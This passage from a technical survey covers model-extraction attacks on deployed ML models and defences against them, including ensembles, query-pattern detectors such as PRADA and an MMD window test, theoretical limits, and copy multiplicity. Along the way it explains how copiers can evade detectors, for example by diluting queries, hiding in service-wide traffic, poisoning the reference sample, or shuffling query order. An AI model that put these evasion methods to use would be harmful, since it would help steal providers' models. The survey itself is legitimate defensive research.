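The provider has to train five models instead of one. Each query still runs only one of them, and on CIFAR-10 the network that chooses which one adds about 2.5% to the computation. Memory use rises fivefold, but a provider with many servers can put a different model on each and route the queries. Honest users with unusual inputs get less useful predictions, and the accuracy tests leave these users out. For example, an ordinary model trained on photographs might make a useful guess about a sketch of a bird, but the models in this ensemble have been trained to disagree on such inputs.

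### Training against the copier

A copier who sends ordinary-looking images defeats both of these defences, and image generators have made such images easy to get. A provider can try to drop the assumption about unusual inputs altogether, by training the served model to be hard to copy. It distils its original model $t$ into several models of different designs and serves their combined output $f_\theta$. Training then has two levels, which in outline are

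$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),t(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\ell(c_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x'))\big],\qquad c_\theta=\arg\min_c\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\ell(c(x'),f_\theta(x'))\big].$$

At the inner level, a simulated attacker queries the ensemble with inputs $x'$, which the provider makes by altering its own data, and trains the best copy $c_\theta$ it can from the answers. At the outer level, the provider trains the ensemble to stay close to the original model on customers' inputs while keeping the copy's error large. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the provider will give up for protection. Solving the inner problem exactly would require training a new copy after every update to the ensemble, so in practice the provider has to approximate it.

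No choice of $\lambda$ removes the conflict between answering customers accurately and preventing copying. If the attacker's inputs look just like the customers', the ensemble must answer both correctly, and the attacker can train a copy on those correct answers. The ensemble can still be harder to imitate if it follows a more jagged function between those inputs, or one that suits its own mix of model designs better than the attacker's. But there is less scope for this the more closely the attacker's data resembles real traffic.

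### Detecting a copier from the pattern of queries

The other option is to notice the copying while it is under way. *PRADA* (2018) looks at the distances between one user's queries. For an ordinary user, the distance from each query to its nearest neighbour tends to follow a bell curve. Queries that an attacker makes by altering earlier ones by fixed amounts don't. The detector applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the distances $d_1,\dots,d_n$:

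$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\,d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(d_i-\bar d\,\big)^2}.$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, and the weights $a_i$ are derived from the normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed, and the detector raises an alarm when $W$ falls too low.

This signal doesn't carry over from images to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied the original test to queries for language models. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so an alarm didn't help identify attackers.

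Their own detector compares the whole mix of recent queries with normal traffic. A sentence encoder turns each query into a list of numbers. The detector takes a window of 1,500 recent queries, $X$, and an equally large sample of past normal queries, $Y$, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)} .$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity of two queries, and the bars are averages over pairs. If both sets come from the same source, queries resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The threshold comes from comparing normal traffic with itself, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues set it at a level that 5% of those comparisons exceed. The detector raised false alarms on only 0.3% of windows, probably because it averages each window's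 score over 20 comparisons, which makes the score less variable.

The next table compares the new detector with others that Liu and colleagues adapted to the same task, over 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the usual ones, and SEAT detects pairs of similar queries.

| Detector | False alarms | Attacker sends 5% of the window | 10% | 25% | 100% |
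|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-window test | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

A service with a million queries a day fills about 667 windows, so a false alarm rate of 0.3% means two false alarms a day, which staff could check by hand. The Mahalanobis detector's rate would mean about 95 a day.

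How well this works against an attacker with many accounts depends on whose queries go into a window. If each window covers one account, the attacker has to send the harmless queries that hide the copying. Keeping the copying queries to 5% takes 19 harmless queries for every useful one, so 100,000 useful answers need two million queries. At the earlier price of \$0.0015 each, this raises the bill from \$150 to \$3,000. Spreading the copying over many small accounts doesn't help by itself, because the detector still caught nearly all purely malicious windows of only 100 queries.

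If a window covers the whole service, an attacker can hide among other customers without extra effort. An attacker who sends 10,000 queries a day to a service that handles a million makes up 1% of the traffic, less than any share Liu and colleagues tested. Short windows make detection even harder: the detector caught an attacker with a 10% share only 4.8% of the time with windows of 100 queries, compared with 93.6% with windows of 1,500. A provider therefore does best to group accounts that seem to belong together, for example by payment details, and test each group.

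An attacker can also pick queries that blend in with ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues tested this on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When the attacker's queries made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Guessing would get about half right. They tested only two such adaptations, both on this task.

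Copying that began before the detector was installed is a bigger problem, because it contaminates the sample of normal traffic. When 1% of that sample came from the attacker, the detection rate for windows in which the attacker sent 5% of the traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of the sample came from the attacker, the detector treated that share of copying as normal, so it flagged only 0.3% of those windows but 62.7% of honest ones.

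The low false alarm rate may not hold in a real service. In these tests, the windows of honest queries came from the same collections as the reference sample, while many attack queries came from elsewhere, such as Wikipedia text sent to a classifier of film reviews. The detector is partly recognising a change of topic, so it could also raise false alarms when a new customer sends a new kind of text, or when an election or school holiday changes what people write about.

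### Watching the course of a search

The Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, the detector that accompanies the DiMEx model-copying attack, combines an ensemble with a record of past queries. The main model answers every query, and the server compares its answers with those of a few smaller models, each trained on part of the data. If too few of the smaller models agree with the main model, the server flags the query. DiMEx looks for inputs on which the main model is uncertain, and smaller models often disagree on those.

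The server also follows the queries through the main model's last hidden layer. Let $h_t$ be that layer's output for query $t$, and $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$ the step from the previous one. The detector averages the cosine between successive steps:

$$S=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\cos\big(v_{t-j},\,v_{t-j+1}\big).$$

A search that keeps moving in one direction gives a positive $S$. Thesia and Suthar expect $S$ to be about 0 for honest users. For unrelated queries, $S$ should be near $-0.5$, because each step moves towards a query and the next step moves away from it. That would make honest users easier to tell apart from a steady search.

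But DiMEx may not search steadily. It sends a group of random variations on each promising image, and steps within a group should also average about $-0.5$. The reported results are still good, as this table for CIFAR-10 shows.

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1 points | 45.1 ms |
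| Agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 13.8 ms |
| Direction check only | 41.2% | 0.5 points | 12.9 ms |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4 points | 14.2 ms |

Thesia and Suthar don't define success for an attack that aims to copy a model. It may mean agreement with the original, since 84.9% is close to what copies reached with 100,000 queries. If so, 21.6% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. They also don't give a false alarm rate or test an attacker who knows about the direction check. Such an attacker could obviously try sending the same queries in a shuffled order, at least if the attack can plan a batch in advance.

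### The limits of watching queries

A detector that never blocked honest customers, but blocked anyone whose queries it could tell apart from theirs, would limit a copier to learning what ordinary inputs and their answers reveal. For some kinds of function, cryptographers believe that no fast method can learn from such examples, so the detector would provably protect those functions. This guarantee does not extend to image classifiers, because their own training shows that they can be learned from ordinary labelled examples.

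Such a detector may also be impossible to build. For functions that a small decision tree can compute, an attacker can in theory send informative queries that no fast detector can distinguish from random ones, so any fast detector that lets honest customers through must also let this attacker through. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is very hard. The result concerns simple functions and a specially constructed attack, so detectors may still catch the cruder methods that copiers use now. But it does rule out a general guarantee based on query patterns alone, and *OML* adds that an attacker with unlimited answers can always reconstruct what the model does.

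### How well a copy replaces the original

A copy that agrees with the original on 96% of inputs sounds like a complete theft. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, argue that it may be less than that, because many different copies fit the same answers equally well. They made one copy of each target with each of two extraction attacks. They then created thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units, and compared the variants' labels with those of a reference copy $h_0$. They report two figures for a set $S$ of variants and $n$ test cases:

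$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)\big],\qquad \text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)\big].$$

Discrepancy is the disagreement of the single most different variant. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one variant disagrees.

For a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the original about 96% of the time. Ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%, depending on how many units were switched off, but discrepancy stayed below 4.4%. For a model that predicts income from census data, discrepancy was 8% to 10% even with few units switched off, so two good copies could make different predictions for up to one person in ten. The gap between the model's predictions for white and Black Americans also differed between variants.

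The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they look, because with 5,000 variants, a case counts as ambiguous if even one variant differs from the reference. In a task about whether people had moved house, ambiguity ranged from 40% to 100% while discrepancy was close to zero, so hardly any variant differed from the reference on more than a few people. Discrepancy is more relevant to an attacker, who uses only one copy.

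Baltz and colleagues also didn't apply the same treatment to the original models. Ordinary retraining can change individual decisions too, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the theft. Agreement of 96% is probably enough for an attacker who wants to sell a cheap X-ray service, but it may not be enough for one who wants to predict what the original will do with a particular person's application. They also leave open how well adversarial examples made on such copies transfer back to the original.

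### What several models reveal about the training data

A provider that runs many models also has more to leak. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* considers an attacker who obtains $m$ of $N$ equally accurate models and averages their predictions to estimate $p$, the true share of positive cases among people with given features. If the models' predictions have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is at most

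$$\sqrt{(p-\mu)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{N-m}{N-1}} .$$

The second term is the variance of a random subset drawn without replacement, which also hides a model's margin from someone searching for adversarial examples. Here the attacker gets rid of it by collecting models. With $N=100$, $\sigma=0.2$ and an average that is off by 0.02, the limit on the error falls from 0.20 with one model to 0.04 with 25.

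The researchers trained decision trees on 100 records and gave an attacker up to 200 of the trees. The attacker then searched for a set of records consistent with all the trees it had received. Releasing more trees made this reconstruction of the training records more accurate, and so did releasing very different trees rather than similar ones. The same variety raised the chance that at least one tree would withstand an attack aimed at the best one, which makes switching models after an attack worthwhile.

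Most of this leakage concerns the data as a whole. The theory suggests that when the dataset is large, releasing many models does little to help anyone tell whether a particular person's record was in it. With 100 records, the attack targeted individual records, so small datasets are at more risk.

The attacker in these experiments had access to the trees themselves, which a provider that only answers queries does not release. The finding applies most directly when customers pool their individual copies of a model, or when a company publishes several models for an audit. A server that picks a single member to answer each query reveals more than one that returns only an average over its members, particularly if an attacker can work out which answers came from the same member.
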